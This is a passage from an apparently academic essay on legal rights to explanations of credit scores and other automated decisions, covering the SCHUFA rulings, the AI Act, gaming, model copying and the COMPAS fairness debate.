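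The Court gave little guidance on how to weigh these interests. A judge must apply proportionality, which broadly means restricting a right no more than necessary, but the ruling doesn't list what usually qualifies as a secret or rank the interests. Two courts could therefore reach different results on similar credit models. A national parliament may not be able to settle the matter, because the Court also said that a member state cannot definitively prescribe the result of the balancing. A European version of Idaho's statute, which removed all trade secret protection from certain court tools, might fail for the same reason as Austria's rule in favour of secrecy.

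Confidential review also puts the applicant at a disadvantage. In the New Jersey DNA case, the defendant's own expert was to examine the code under a protective order. In the European procedure, the judge may be the only person outside the firm who sees the material, in which case the applicant cannot point out mistakes in it. The Viennese court asked what rights she should have in that situation, but the EU Court answered this question together with several others and did not specify any rights.

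The EU directive on trade secrets offers a possible approach. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, it allows courts to limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Courts can also publish judgments with the secret passages removed. Those rules were written for a different type of case, but a judge could similarly let an applicant's lawyer or expert examine the decision-making model on her behalf.

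The EU Court left it to the Viennese court to decide what CK should receive. But such a ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. The most closely watched test of the ruling came in Germany.

### German courts and the weights in the score

In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest court for civil cases, ruled in SCHUFA's favor. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), the court treated the score formula, the weighting of individual elements and the make-up of the comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the interest in transparency. It was interpreting an older German statute and relied on its reading of the legislature's intent. The GDPR changed the law that German judges had to apply when it took effect in 2018, but for years credit bureaus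 could still cite the 2014 ruling.

Four people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 brought the challenge. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the bureau compares the data it holds about a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past, and calculates the probability that the person will pay. The data include past payment defaults, recent credit applications and the length of a person's credit history. One point in dispute was how much each type of data contributes to the score.

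One claimant's letter contained a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that the claimant's stated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent in response to enquiries from the same bank. Although the letter contained plenty of information, it did not explain this variation, and the claimant could not have used it to work out what, if anything, was wrong.

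A regional court in Chemnitz rejected a man's request for SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated his score. On 7 October 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly reversed this decision and did the same in three parallel cases. In his case, it ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how meaningful the score was, but did not require it to reveal the algorithm.

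SCHUFA appealed, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of all four judgments that went against the bureau and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. It did so mainly because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. The federal judges also found two parts of the order too vague, namely the criteria with the "strongest" influence and the "meaningfulness" of a score, and gave the claimants a chance to rephrase them.

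SCHUFA lost the argument on secrecy, however. The judges ruled that if a score did decide the outcome, SCHUFA must do more than list the types of data and rate each on a scale from "++" to "–". It must explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It cannot refuse on the general ground that such explanations would disclose a business secret. Following the EU Court, the judges held that even a real secret has no absolute protection, and that a court or authority must weigh it against the applicant's interest.

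Suppose a credit bureau's letter rates someone's credit history "++" and her recent credit applications "–". Without the weights, she can't tell whether the good rating outweighs the bad one. If the bureau adds that recent applications count for about twice as much as the length of her history, she knows that applying for several more loans would be a mistake, though she still couldn't reproduce the score. It is unsettled whether SCHUFA has to give proportions like this or can describe the weights in words. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that the Dresden court must decide how detailed the explanation has to be.

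### Proving that the score decided the outcome

Whether or not a trade secret is involved, a person has a right to this explanation only if a bank, shop or other company relied decisively on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. This condition follows from the 2023 ruling, in which the court treated a score as a "decision" only because somebody drew strongly on it.

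A refused applicant rarely knows how her bank reached its decision, and some German courts had left her to find out for herself. In June 2025, the appeal court in Nuremberg placed the whole burden of proof on the consumer (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It reasoned that the bureau could not be expected to supply the missing facts, because it did not know how the bank had decided either. The court described the bureau's position fairly, but its ruling meant that the right could fail simply because the knowledge was divided among three parties.

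The Federal Court of Justice expressly departed from this approach, which it also found in decisions from courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich and Stuttgart. It relied on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. The claimant still has to prove that the bureau sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on this. SCHUFA could do so, for example, with evidence that the bank had refused the customer because her income was too low.

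The fact that a bank requested a score before refusing an application is fairly weak evidence that the score caused the refusal. A bank that requests a score for every application will have requested one before every refusal, including those that had nothing to do with the score, so the presumption will sometimes be wrong. But an error does little harm, because the bureau only has to explain a calculation it did perform. Without the presumption, many people who were refused because of their score would get no explanation. The bureau can also get evidence from the bank, which is its customer, more easily than the applicant can.

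Another argument was that German banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness independently, so a credit bureau's score cannot be decisive. The judges rejected this because this legal duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

The condition makes it especially doubtful that people have a right to an explanation of SCHUFA's "base score", a percentage that it reports to consumers. In the case that Pfitzer describes, it was 20.22 per cent. SCHUFA says that it calculates this score only for the person's own information and never sends it to companies. If the Dresden court accepts this, no company can have relied on the score, and SCHUFA does not have to explain it under the GDPR. That would matter less in practice if SCHUFA calculates a bank's score by adjusting the base score for the industry, because an explanation of the bank's score would then have to cover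 much of the base score too.

Austria's courts apply the same condition, which can defeat a claim. In April 2021, a man asked a credit bureau for information, two years after a mail-order company had looked up his score. The lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and considered this sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the country's highest administrative court, overturned the decision on 11 June 2026. It held that the possibility that a score had played a part was not enough, and that the lower court had not found that the company had taken any specific decision about him.

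The German and Austrian rulings are compatible. A German claimant must also point to an actual adverse decision, and the presumption only helps her connect it to the score. The Austrian judges did not have to consider whether timing could prove this connection, because the lower court had not established that there was a decision to explain. Identifying a decision can still be difficult for a customer, who may not realise that a web shop has refused him anything if it never offers him payment by invoice.

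### Who won the October judgments

Hubrig reports that SCHUFA presented the judgments as a victory. In a formal sense it was right, because it won all four appeals, has no general duty to explain its weighting to everyone who asks, and may not have to explain the base score. Some commentators also thought the cases mattered little because they concerned letters from 2023, and SCHUFA has since introduced a new score based on twelve published criteria.

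Hubrig thinks this view misses the importance of the rulings, which she regards as both progress and a setback. She welcomes the courts' presumption that when a score is sent and a refusal follows, the score caused the refusal. But she objects that the right now arises only after the damage, so someone who wants to understand the system before applying for a flat or a loan has to wait until they are refused. She thinks this reduces the right of access from a way to control one's own data to a way to limit harm afterwards.

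The criticism has force, because an explanation before an application could prevent a wrongful refusal, while one that arrives months later may come after somebody else has rented the flat. The words "at least in those cases" in Article 15 might have supported a broader right, but neither the German nor the Austrian court read them that way. But Hubrig goes a little too far in suggesting that people who have not been refused have no means of control, since they can still see the data a bureau holds about them and correct mistakes.

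SCHUFA's victory will also help it less in future cases. The company won because the Dresden court had not examined whether the scores were decisive, and the federal judges then made it much easier to prove that they are. Applicants whom a bank refuses shortly after requesting a score are considerably better off under the October judgments than under the law as most German appeal courts had applied it. The judgments are worse than the Dresden ones for people who have not been refused, or who want to know whether the scoring method is any good.

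### New rules in Germany and the AI Act

Germany's legislature responded to the 2023 ruling with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. It permits certain automated decisions based on scores, using the GDPR's exception for decisions that national law authorises. It also restricts the data that may go into the scores, whereas an explanation leaves those data unchanged. According to *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), a report on the business news site Mittelstand Cafe, scores may no longer use age, sex, name, account movements or address data.

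The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but argued that a draft from early 2026 failed to provide it. It objected in particular that the ban on address data had no exceptions.

The new section, which bans the use of certain data, applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22 and does not by itself provide a legal basis for processing personal data. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of German data protection authorities, set out this position in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), six days after the section took effect. The bans do not directly bind a bank that treats a score as one minor consideration among many. The authorities still expect companies to take the bans into account when they justify other kinds of scoring, for example by weighing their own interests against the customer's.

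Section 37a should not weaken the right to an explanation. Article 15 applies to automated decisions whether or not an exception permits them, so a bureau that can now defend its scoring as lawful must still explain it. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed that a claimant does not have to show that the decision was unlawful.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. It covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. A person can request an explanation if a decision based on such a system significantly affects her in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

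This right would fill some of the gaps in the GDPR. It does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an applicant could use it without showing that her bank relied decisively on a score. She would also send her request to the bank, which knows how it used the score. But the bank may know little about how the bureau calculated it, so the relevant knowledge could again be split between the two. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not cover scoring methods too simple to count as AI under the Act.

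Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed high-risk uses, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it relies on them to define which systems are high-risk. A postponement would therefore leave the article in force but let banks argue that it did not yet cover any system.

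### What a refused applicant can obtain

A person in Germany who is turned down by a bank today can first ask the credit bureau for her data and the scores it has sent out. If the bureau sent the bank a score shortly before the refusal, she can then ask how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings. She can also have errors corrected. If the bureau claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, she can go to a data protection authority or a court, which must look at the information in question before deciding.

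Her position is less clear if the bank calculated the score itself and one of its employees then made the decision. The 2023 ruling dealt with a score that one organisation passed to another, and was partly meant to prevent a gap in responsibility between them. A single bank has no such gap, so it could argue that its employee, not its software, made the decision. A customer who receives the loan at a higher interest rate may also have difficulty, because the German judges described the condition in terms of whether a company enters into, carries out or ends a contract.

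The applicant will not normally see the formula or a full account of the calculation. She also cannot use the GDPR to find out how reliable the scoring model is, because the Federal Court of Justice held that the right of access does not cover information about the model's scientific soundness. She might learn that recent loan applications lowered her score, but not how often the model gives low scores to people who would have repaid. She has no right to other people's results either, so she cannot check the model for bias.

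## Gaming, copying and disclosing different things to different audiences

A lender with no rivals might still want to keep its scoring formula secret, because applicants could use it to get loans they will not repay. Public bodies also worry about gaming. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) list this fear, along with suppliers' commercial interests and poor record-keeping, among the possible reasons why the British government reveals so little about its automated systems. The fear is sometimes justified, but usually only for some of the information an organisation withholds.

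### What applicants do with a published pass mark

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 70 points, and approval is worth €100 to an applicant. Applicants can fake extra points, say with doctored payslips, for €8 each. Someone with an honest score of 60 needs ten points, pays €80 and ends up €20 better off. Someone with 55 would have to spend €120, more than approval is worth, so they don't fake any. Faking is profitable when an applicant is less than 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 points short, so everyone with an honest score between 57.5 and 70 games the system.

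Suppose that 320 people apply, that their honest scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90, and that only those with 70 or more would repay. If nobody games the score, the lender approves 160 people and all of them repay. If everyone knows the pass mark, another 100 people fake their way up to it, and the lender makes 100 bad loans. The fakers spend €50 each on average, or €5,000 in total.

The lender could respond by raising the pass mark to 82.5. Only people with honest scores above 70 would then find it worthwhile to reach the mark, so the lender would again approve the right people. Applicants would still waste €5,000 on faking, but the money would now come from the 100 creditworthy people with honest scores between 70 and 82.5, who would have to cheat to get loans they deserve. If half of them refused, the lender would turn away 50 good customers. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic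 Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) notes similar earlier findings that a decision-maker who commits to a rule with gaming in mind can gain while placing a heavier burden on society.

Spot checks would harm honest applicants less. Suppose the lender investigates one application in ten, and a faker it catches loses the loan and pays a €400 penalty. Faking is then worth 0.9 × €100 − 0.1 × €400 = €50, before subtracting the cost of faking the points. Only people within 6.25 points of the pass mark would game the score, half as many as before. The "lever" in the title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) is the risk of an audit. It works against forged documents, but a lender can't penalise people for legal tricks.

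### Faking, correcting and improving

Gaming means faking something to get an approval one doesn't deserve. Some people who change their behaviour after learning the rules are not doing this. An applicant who pays off a credit card may raise her score, but she also becomes more likely to repay the loan. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a job applicant who removes signs of her gender from her CV because the software wrongly counts them against her. This doesn't make her better qualified, but it saves her from a wrongful refusal.

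They argue that disclosure can cause serious gaming only when four conditions are met. The system must measure something that is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change what it measures. The change must take little enough effort or money to be worthwhile, and it must leave them no more deserving than before. A criminal record fails the second condition, because nobody can change their past.

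They illustrate the first condition with a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a couple of days. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, it can publish the rule safely, because few people without that devotion would do so much unpaid work to get the job. Accurate measures are usually hard to game for this reason, but there are exceptions. Police might identify gang members very accurately by watching who enters a hideout, but the gang can move once it learns of this.

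Cofone and Strandburg also think that people will struggle to game a model with many variables, since they cannot tell which combination of changes would help. This argument is weaker when people pool what they know. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to coordinate and game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept updating the system to make gaming harder.

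### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed, but the prediction would become less reliable once parents found out and bought books that nobody reads.

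"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, who starts with features x, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant gains 2 by getting accepted and will change if the cheapest way to do so costs less than 2. This threshold corresponds to the €100 in the loan example. Jury wants its decision to be correct for the original x, even after Contestant has responded to the rule.

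How hard it is to find a good rule depends on the costs of faking. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, those of the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The loan example fits this form, because faking costs 8 times the new score minus 8 times the old one. Their method can come as close as one likes to the best accuracy that any published rule could achieve. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was partly wrong.

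When costs can take any form, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar hardness result for a more modest goal, finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. These results concern worst cases, so a particular lender may still find a good rule.

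Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust defence against gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results, though they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. Their model also leaves out one of the main benefits of disclosure, which is that people can learn how to improve. The decision-maker in the model judges people by their original features, so any change they make, including paying off a debt, counts as gaming.

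### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Secrecy can even reduce accuracy. According to Cofone and Strandburg, a 2021 study by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues found that a published rule designed to withstand gaming can make fewer errors than a secret one.

The loan example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the lender expects gaming and secretly raises the pass mark to 82.5, while applicants believe it is still 70. The 100 creditworthy people with scores between 70 and 82.5 see no need to fake anything, and the lender refuses them all. They would have reached the new mark if the lender had published it. This result assumes that the lender has allowed for gaming by people who know the rule, and that the applicants have guessed the rule wrongly. If the lender had kept the mark at 70 and nobody had guessed it, secrecy would have produced perfect decisions without burdening anyone. Secrecy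 therefore works best when applicants know nothing about the rule, and becomes riskier when they act on rumours.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hiring from a different argument. In their model, a firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented applicants. It looks at two features of each applicant. The first makes people more productive, and talented people can improve it more easily than others. The second is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows the firm uses it can fake it with almost no effort. In an invented example, the first feature might be programming skill and the second an interest in chess.

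If a firm keeps its hiring rule secret, applicants know that programming matters but not that chess does. Talented applicants don't study programming very hard, because their chess already sets them apart. If the firm publishes the rule, everybody claims to play chess, and talented applicants have to distinguish themselves by programming. If they can learn it much more easily than others, only they make the effort, and the firm can identify them. If their advantage is small, both groups study and the firm hires both, but it still gains if programming skill raises productivity enough.

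The firm can therefore benefit from publishing its rule even if it loses a feature that predicted talent well. In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants would prefer the rule to stay secret, because they have to do the extra studying. The model isn't based on data from real employers, and its result would apply to lending only if the formula rewarded something borrowers can actually improve. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that a decision-maker always loses when people learn how to fake part of its test.

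### The Dutch fraud model

The Dutch government relied on the gaming argument to defend SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie. Public bodies used SyRI to link their records and identify people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more for less probable ones, and picked out cases that reached a cut-off. Analysts reviewed these cases before submitting any "risk reports", which could stay on file for two years. The authorities had no duty to tell people that they were the subject of a report.

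When civil society groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI, it refused to disclose the warning signs or the model, saying citizens could then adjust their conduct. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, while the claimants thought it used deep learning. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but it did not have enough information to verify the state's description or its claim that inspectors had validated the model.

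The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It was particularly concerned about bias because the authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem districts, and outsiders could not tell whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

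Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. However, the judges left some room for secrecy, because they objected to it without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". A thorough, confidential review by an independent body might have met part of that objection.

Some of the state's fears were reasonable. In a project that began in 2005, before SyRI, officials used welfare recipients' water consumption to check their living arrangements. Anyone who knew this could have left a tap running in an empty flat. Other warning signs are harder to exploit. The legislative history gives the example of a bank account that the tax authority knows about but the municipal social services do not. A claimant who learns of this check might hide the money better, but might also declare the account, as the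 law requires. A validation report that shows only how often the model was wrong would not help anyone game the model. The state could have made a case for hiding particular warning signs, but it withheld the whole model and the evidence that the model worked.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Outsiders may be able to reconstruct a secret model from its outputs, a technique computer scientists call model extraction. This matters to vendors because a rival could use the copy. It also makes gaming easier, since anyone with a copy can privately test changes to an application until one succeeds.

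The simplest target is a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A score that adds up d weighted inputs and a constant, b, can be copied using d + 1 exact answers. Suppose the inputs are income in thousands of euros and the number of late payments. A copier submits an invented applicant with no income and no late payments, who scores 20, so b is 20. A second applicant, with an income of 1 and no late payments, scores 21.5, so each thousand euros adds 1.5 points. A third, with no income and one late payment, scores 14, so each late payment subtracts 6 points. The copier can now calculate that someone with an income of 40 and two late payments will score 20 + 60 − 12 = 68. The queries must be well chosen, because a copier who only submits applicants without late payments can't learn how much a late payment lowers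 the score.

An explanation can further reduce the work of copying a model. If the lender tells the last applicant that her 68 points consist of a base of 20, plus 60 for income and minus 12 for late payments, a copier can get the whole formula from one letter. If the lender reveals only whether it has approved someone, a copier must search for the income at which the decision changes, halving the range with each query. A refusal letter that states how much more income the applicant needed would make those queries unnecessary. The EU Court of Justice suggested that firms might give people this kind of explanation.

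A vendor's fear of copying is most credible if the model was expensive to develop and outsiders can submit as many invented cases as they like and get exact scores back, as on a website that gives instant quotes. It is less credible for an ordinary bank loan, where outsiders can rarely submit queries at will. Hardt and colleagues' warning that outsiders can learn a rule from its results can still hold there, because an applicant who wants to game a rule needs to know much less about it than a rival who wants to sell it. Black-box models are also harder to copy, since they have many more unknowns and do not simply add up their inputs.

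When a model is easy to copy by querying it, keeping its weights secret does little to protect it. The vendor would do better to limit the number of queries or round the scores, and it could still give each real applicant the reasons for the decision.

Sometimes a person needs to run a model to challenge it. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a 2008 case in which a British health body had used a model to judge whether the drug company Eisai's drugs were cost-effective, and Eisai asked for a fully working version. The Court of Appeal held that refusing was unfair and rejected the body's arguments about confidentiality and cost. With a working version, Eisai could submit as many cases as it liked, which is also the access someone would want for copying the model.

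### Whom the secrecy serves

Decision-makers can behave strategically too, and Cofone and Strandburg base their case for disclosure on this. They describe it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) who can't easily see what the agent is doing. They treat the public as the principal and government agencies as its agents, because agencies exercise power on the public's behalf. They also treat private lenders, employers and landlords as agents for some purposes, because anti-discrimination laws make them responsible for carrying out public aims.

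The claim about private companies is debatable. A bank works for its owners, and a law against discrimination arguably limits how it may do so without making it work for the public. But most of the argument requires only the weaker premise that a bank doesn't suffer all the harm when it wrongly refuses someone, and that outsiders can't see whether it could have avoided the mistake.

Under these conditions, organisations designing a system may spend too little on quality, or concentrate on the mistakes that people will blame them for. Officials face criticism when a defendant they release reoffends, but few people notice when they detain someone unnecessarily. Cofone and Strandburg also cite a finding that the predictive policing program PredPol had a false-positive rate of at least 99.4 per cent. They argue that police departments would complain if the program missed a crime but have little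 reason to complain about false alarms, and that the people it wrongly flags have no say.

The same organisations then decide what to disclose. If they reveal a poor design, they risk lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They can hardly admit that they want to hide poor work, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the danger of gaming or copying. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision-makers should not have the final word on secrecy, even though some of their concerns are genuine.

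### Reading an error profile

Cofone and Strandburg would start with a system's error profile to tell genuine concerns about disclosure from excuses. A system that makes few mistakes for any group shows little sign of poor design and is probably hard to game, though its owner may still have a good trade secret claim if the details meet the legal test. If a system produces many false positives and many false negatives, there is little worth protecting, and people who manipulate it may well be correcting its errors. Claims about gaming deserve the most attention when a system falls between these extremes, where the pattern of its mistakes can help show whether the claims are sincere.

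The invented lender below has 1,000 applicants from two groups. Three-quarters of each group would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 150 |
| Wrongly refused | 30 (5% of those who would repay) | 18 (12%) |
| Would default | 200 | 50 |
| Wrongly approved | 50 (25% of those who would default) | 2 (4%) |
| All errors | 80 (10% of applicants) | 20 (10%) |

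The lender could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy for both groups. Yet a creditworthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused a loan as one in group A, and a bad risk in group A is about six times as likely to get one. Cofone and Strandburg see a similar pattern in COMPAS, the sentencing tool in the Loomis case. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed black defendants and more often benefited white defendants.

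Under their scheme, this profile creates a presumption that something is wrong with the design, and the lender has to justify the pattern or disclose more. It might reply that it has less data on group B, which could be true, but then the public or a regulator should be able to decide whether it ought to collect more. If the lender says it can't reveal anything because applicants would game the system, the 50 wrongful approvals in group A weaken that claim, and it has to explain why a few more bad loans would do serious harm when it already tolerates so many. The claim would be more believable from a lender with many wrongful refusals and hardly any wrongful approvals, since that lender has evidently tried to avoid the kind of mistake that gaming produces.

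A skewed profile can also have an innocent explanation. Denying food stamps to a family that needs them is probably worse than giving them to one that doesn't, so a good system might be designed to err on the generous side. Differences between groups can be innocent too. If one group repaid less often than the other, even a score that predicted repayment equally well for both could produce unequal error rates. This lender can't use that defence, because both groups repay at the same rate. Cofone and Strandburg allow for innocent explanations by letting the decision-maker rebut the presumption.

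### Who gets to see what

The next step in their scheme is differentiated disclosure. They consider publication to everyone ideal, but would disclose some details only to people who can examine the system on the public's behalf.

| Recipient | What they could receive | What the limit protects against |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Error profile, decisions by group, purpose of the system, sources of its data | Wide release of details that people could fake or rivals could copy |
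| Decision subjects | Factors that help them correct mistakes or really improve their position | Cheap faking |
| Expert agencies and independent auditors | Code, model and data | Leaks to applicants and competitors |
| Courts, and the parties' lawyers and experts | Whatever the case requires, under a protective order or in a judge's confidential review | Use of the material outside the case |
| Approved researchers | Access for specified tests | Other uses of the same access |

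Disclosure would come in stages. The information in the first row would have to be published for every important system before anyone used it, and a suspicious profile would lead to requests for more detail. If the design turned out to be poor, Cofone and Strandburg would also let competitors see more of it, since someone might build a better one. They also warn that a general description can leave out important details. An employer may truthfully say that its software follows a principle of fairness without revealing whether its training data favoured one group.

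Under such a scheme, the Dutch state could have published how many of the people SyRI flagged had done nothing wrong, shown the warning signs to an independent inspector, and kept from the public only the signs that people could easily evade.

### Measuring the errors and checking the auditor

The scheme depends on the error profile, which the developer would have to produce in most cases. Cofone and Strandburg think developers are best placed to do this because they have the data, but developers also have the most to hide. They could choose flattering test data or merge a small group into a larger one. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require developers to follow best practice and publish their method along with the results. They would treat a deployer's claim to have no error profile as a failure in itself, and suggest that policymakers might ban the system.

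Even an honest lender would struggle to fill in the table above. It can count the 52 people who default, but has to estimate the 48 it wrongly refused. It could do this by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In group B it refuses 66 people, of whom 18 would repay. If it lent to 11 of them, about three should repay, but by chance the number could easily be one or five. The other eight or so would default, at the lender's expense. The lender could avoid these losses by having experts review a sample of refusals more thoroughly, but the experts may share the system's biases. The estimates are least reliable for small groups, which often have the most reason to worry about bias.

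If nobody can measure the errors, Cofone and Strandburg would use approval rates by group instead. These are easy to calculate, and a large difference is a good reason to ask questions. In this example, the lender approves 620 of 800 people in group A and 134 of 200 in group B, or about 78 and 67 per cent. These rates alone don't show whether the lender is too strict with group B or too generous with group A.

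An outside auditor could verify the developer's figures but may have its own reasons to go easy on the company. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that every intermediary introduces a new principal-agent problem. They recommend considering who pays auditors, and suggest that group representatives, such as unions, might need a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. They consider government agencies most suitable for overseeing private companies. Auditors also need to know enough about both data science and the field in question, and few people do.

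The SyRI case shows how an official check can fail. A national steering group advised on each proposed project, but its advice was not binding. Its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, including the inspectorate that analysed the data and could also take part in the projects.

Auditors would have more reason to be careful if someone else could test their conclusions. A consumer group could collect refusal letters from thousands of borrowers and compare them with the lender's published figures. This would work only if the letters gave precise reasons, and with enough of these letters the group could also copy the model.

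## Why organisations fear losing control of how disclosures are read

An organisation may hesitate to publish facts about a system even when nobody could copy or game it, because the organisation can't control how people interpret those facts. The invented lender, for example, made mistakes on 10 per cent of applicants in both groups, but wrongly refused 12 per cent of creditworthy people in group B and 5 per cent in group A. If it publishes these figures, a newspaper may quote the 12 per cent and leave out the warning that the lender estimated it from a small sample. A campaign group may judge the lender by its wrongful refusals, although the lender would prefer to be judged by its overall accuracy. A lawyer for refused applicants can use the figures in a discrimination claim.

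The lender pays for all of this, but other people get most of the benefit. Cofone and Strandburg use this imbalance to explain why organisations hide poor designs. The imbalance also gives a lender with a better system than most a reason to keep quiet, because a rival that wrongly refuses 20 per cent of group B avoids these costs by publishing nothing.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that sellers will disclose voluntarily if buyers assume the worst about those who stay silent. The best sellers publish to set themselves apart, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent. This works only if buyers notice the silence and can compare what the others publish. People with credit scores often don't look at the information available to them. Fiedler (2026), discussing survey data from the comparison site Verivox, notes that many Germans had apparently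 never used their free right to see the data that SCHUFA, the credit bureau, holds about them. In addition, a credit bureau's customers are banks and shops, so the people it scores can't punish its silence by going elsewhere.

### Two different fears

An organisation that says it fears being misunderstood may really fear accurate criticism. One test is whether more true information would remove the criticism. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lender refuses a third of applicants from group B, and readers conclude that it refuses a third of the creditworthy ones. The lender can answer that most of the people it refused would have defaulted, and readers who accept the figures will drop that complaint. But if the complaint is that creditworthy applicants from group B are more than twice as likely to be refused as those from group A, more detail about the system will only confirm it.

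A critic and an organisation can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the system is fair, because they judge it by different standards. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used in the Loomis case.

### Two readings of the COMPAS data

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They then checked court records to see who faced a new charge within two years. Northpointe, the vendor, had no say in this because one of its customers held the records. ProPublica published its findings in *Machine Bias* that May. In the figures below, which come from that article, "high risk" includes people whom COMPAS rated as medium risk.

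| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated high risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 per cent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent) as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

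Northpointe replied in July 2016, in a paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. Among the people COMPAS had rated high risk, 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. A high score therefore meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and Northpointe concluded that the tool was fair.

Northpointe's and ProPublica's percentages come from the same eight numbers. Northpointe's are more useful to a judge deciding how seriously to take a score, while ProPublica's are more useful to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being labelled dangerous anyway.

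### Why the two readings conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a score usually cannot satisfy both standards. Her argument rests on an identity, an equation that holds for any score that divides people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, which Northpointe stressed. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. ProPublica's criticism centred on this rate.

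The identity follows from counting. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend. If the FNR is 0.4, the score correctly rates 60 per cent of those 500, or 300 people, as high risk. If the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone rated high risk, so the score rated 500 people high risk, 200 of them incorrectly. Since 500 people did not reoffend, the FPR is 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent.

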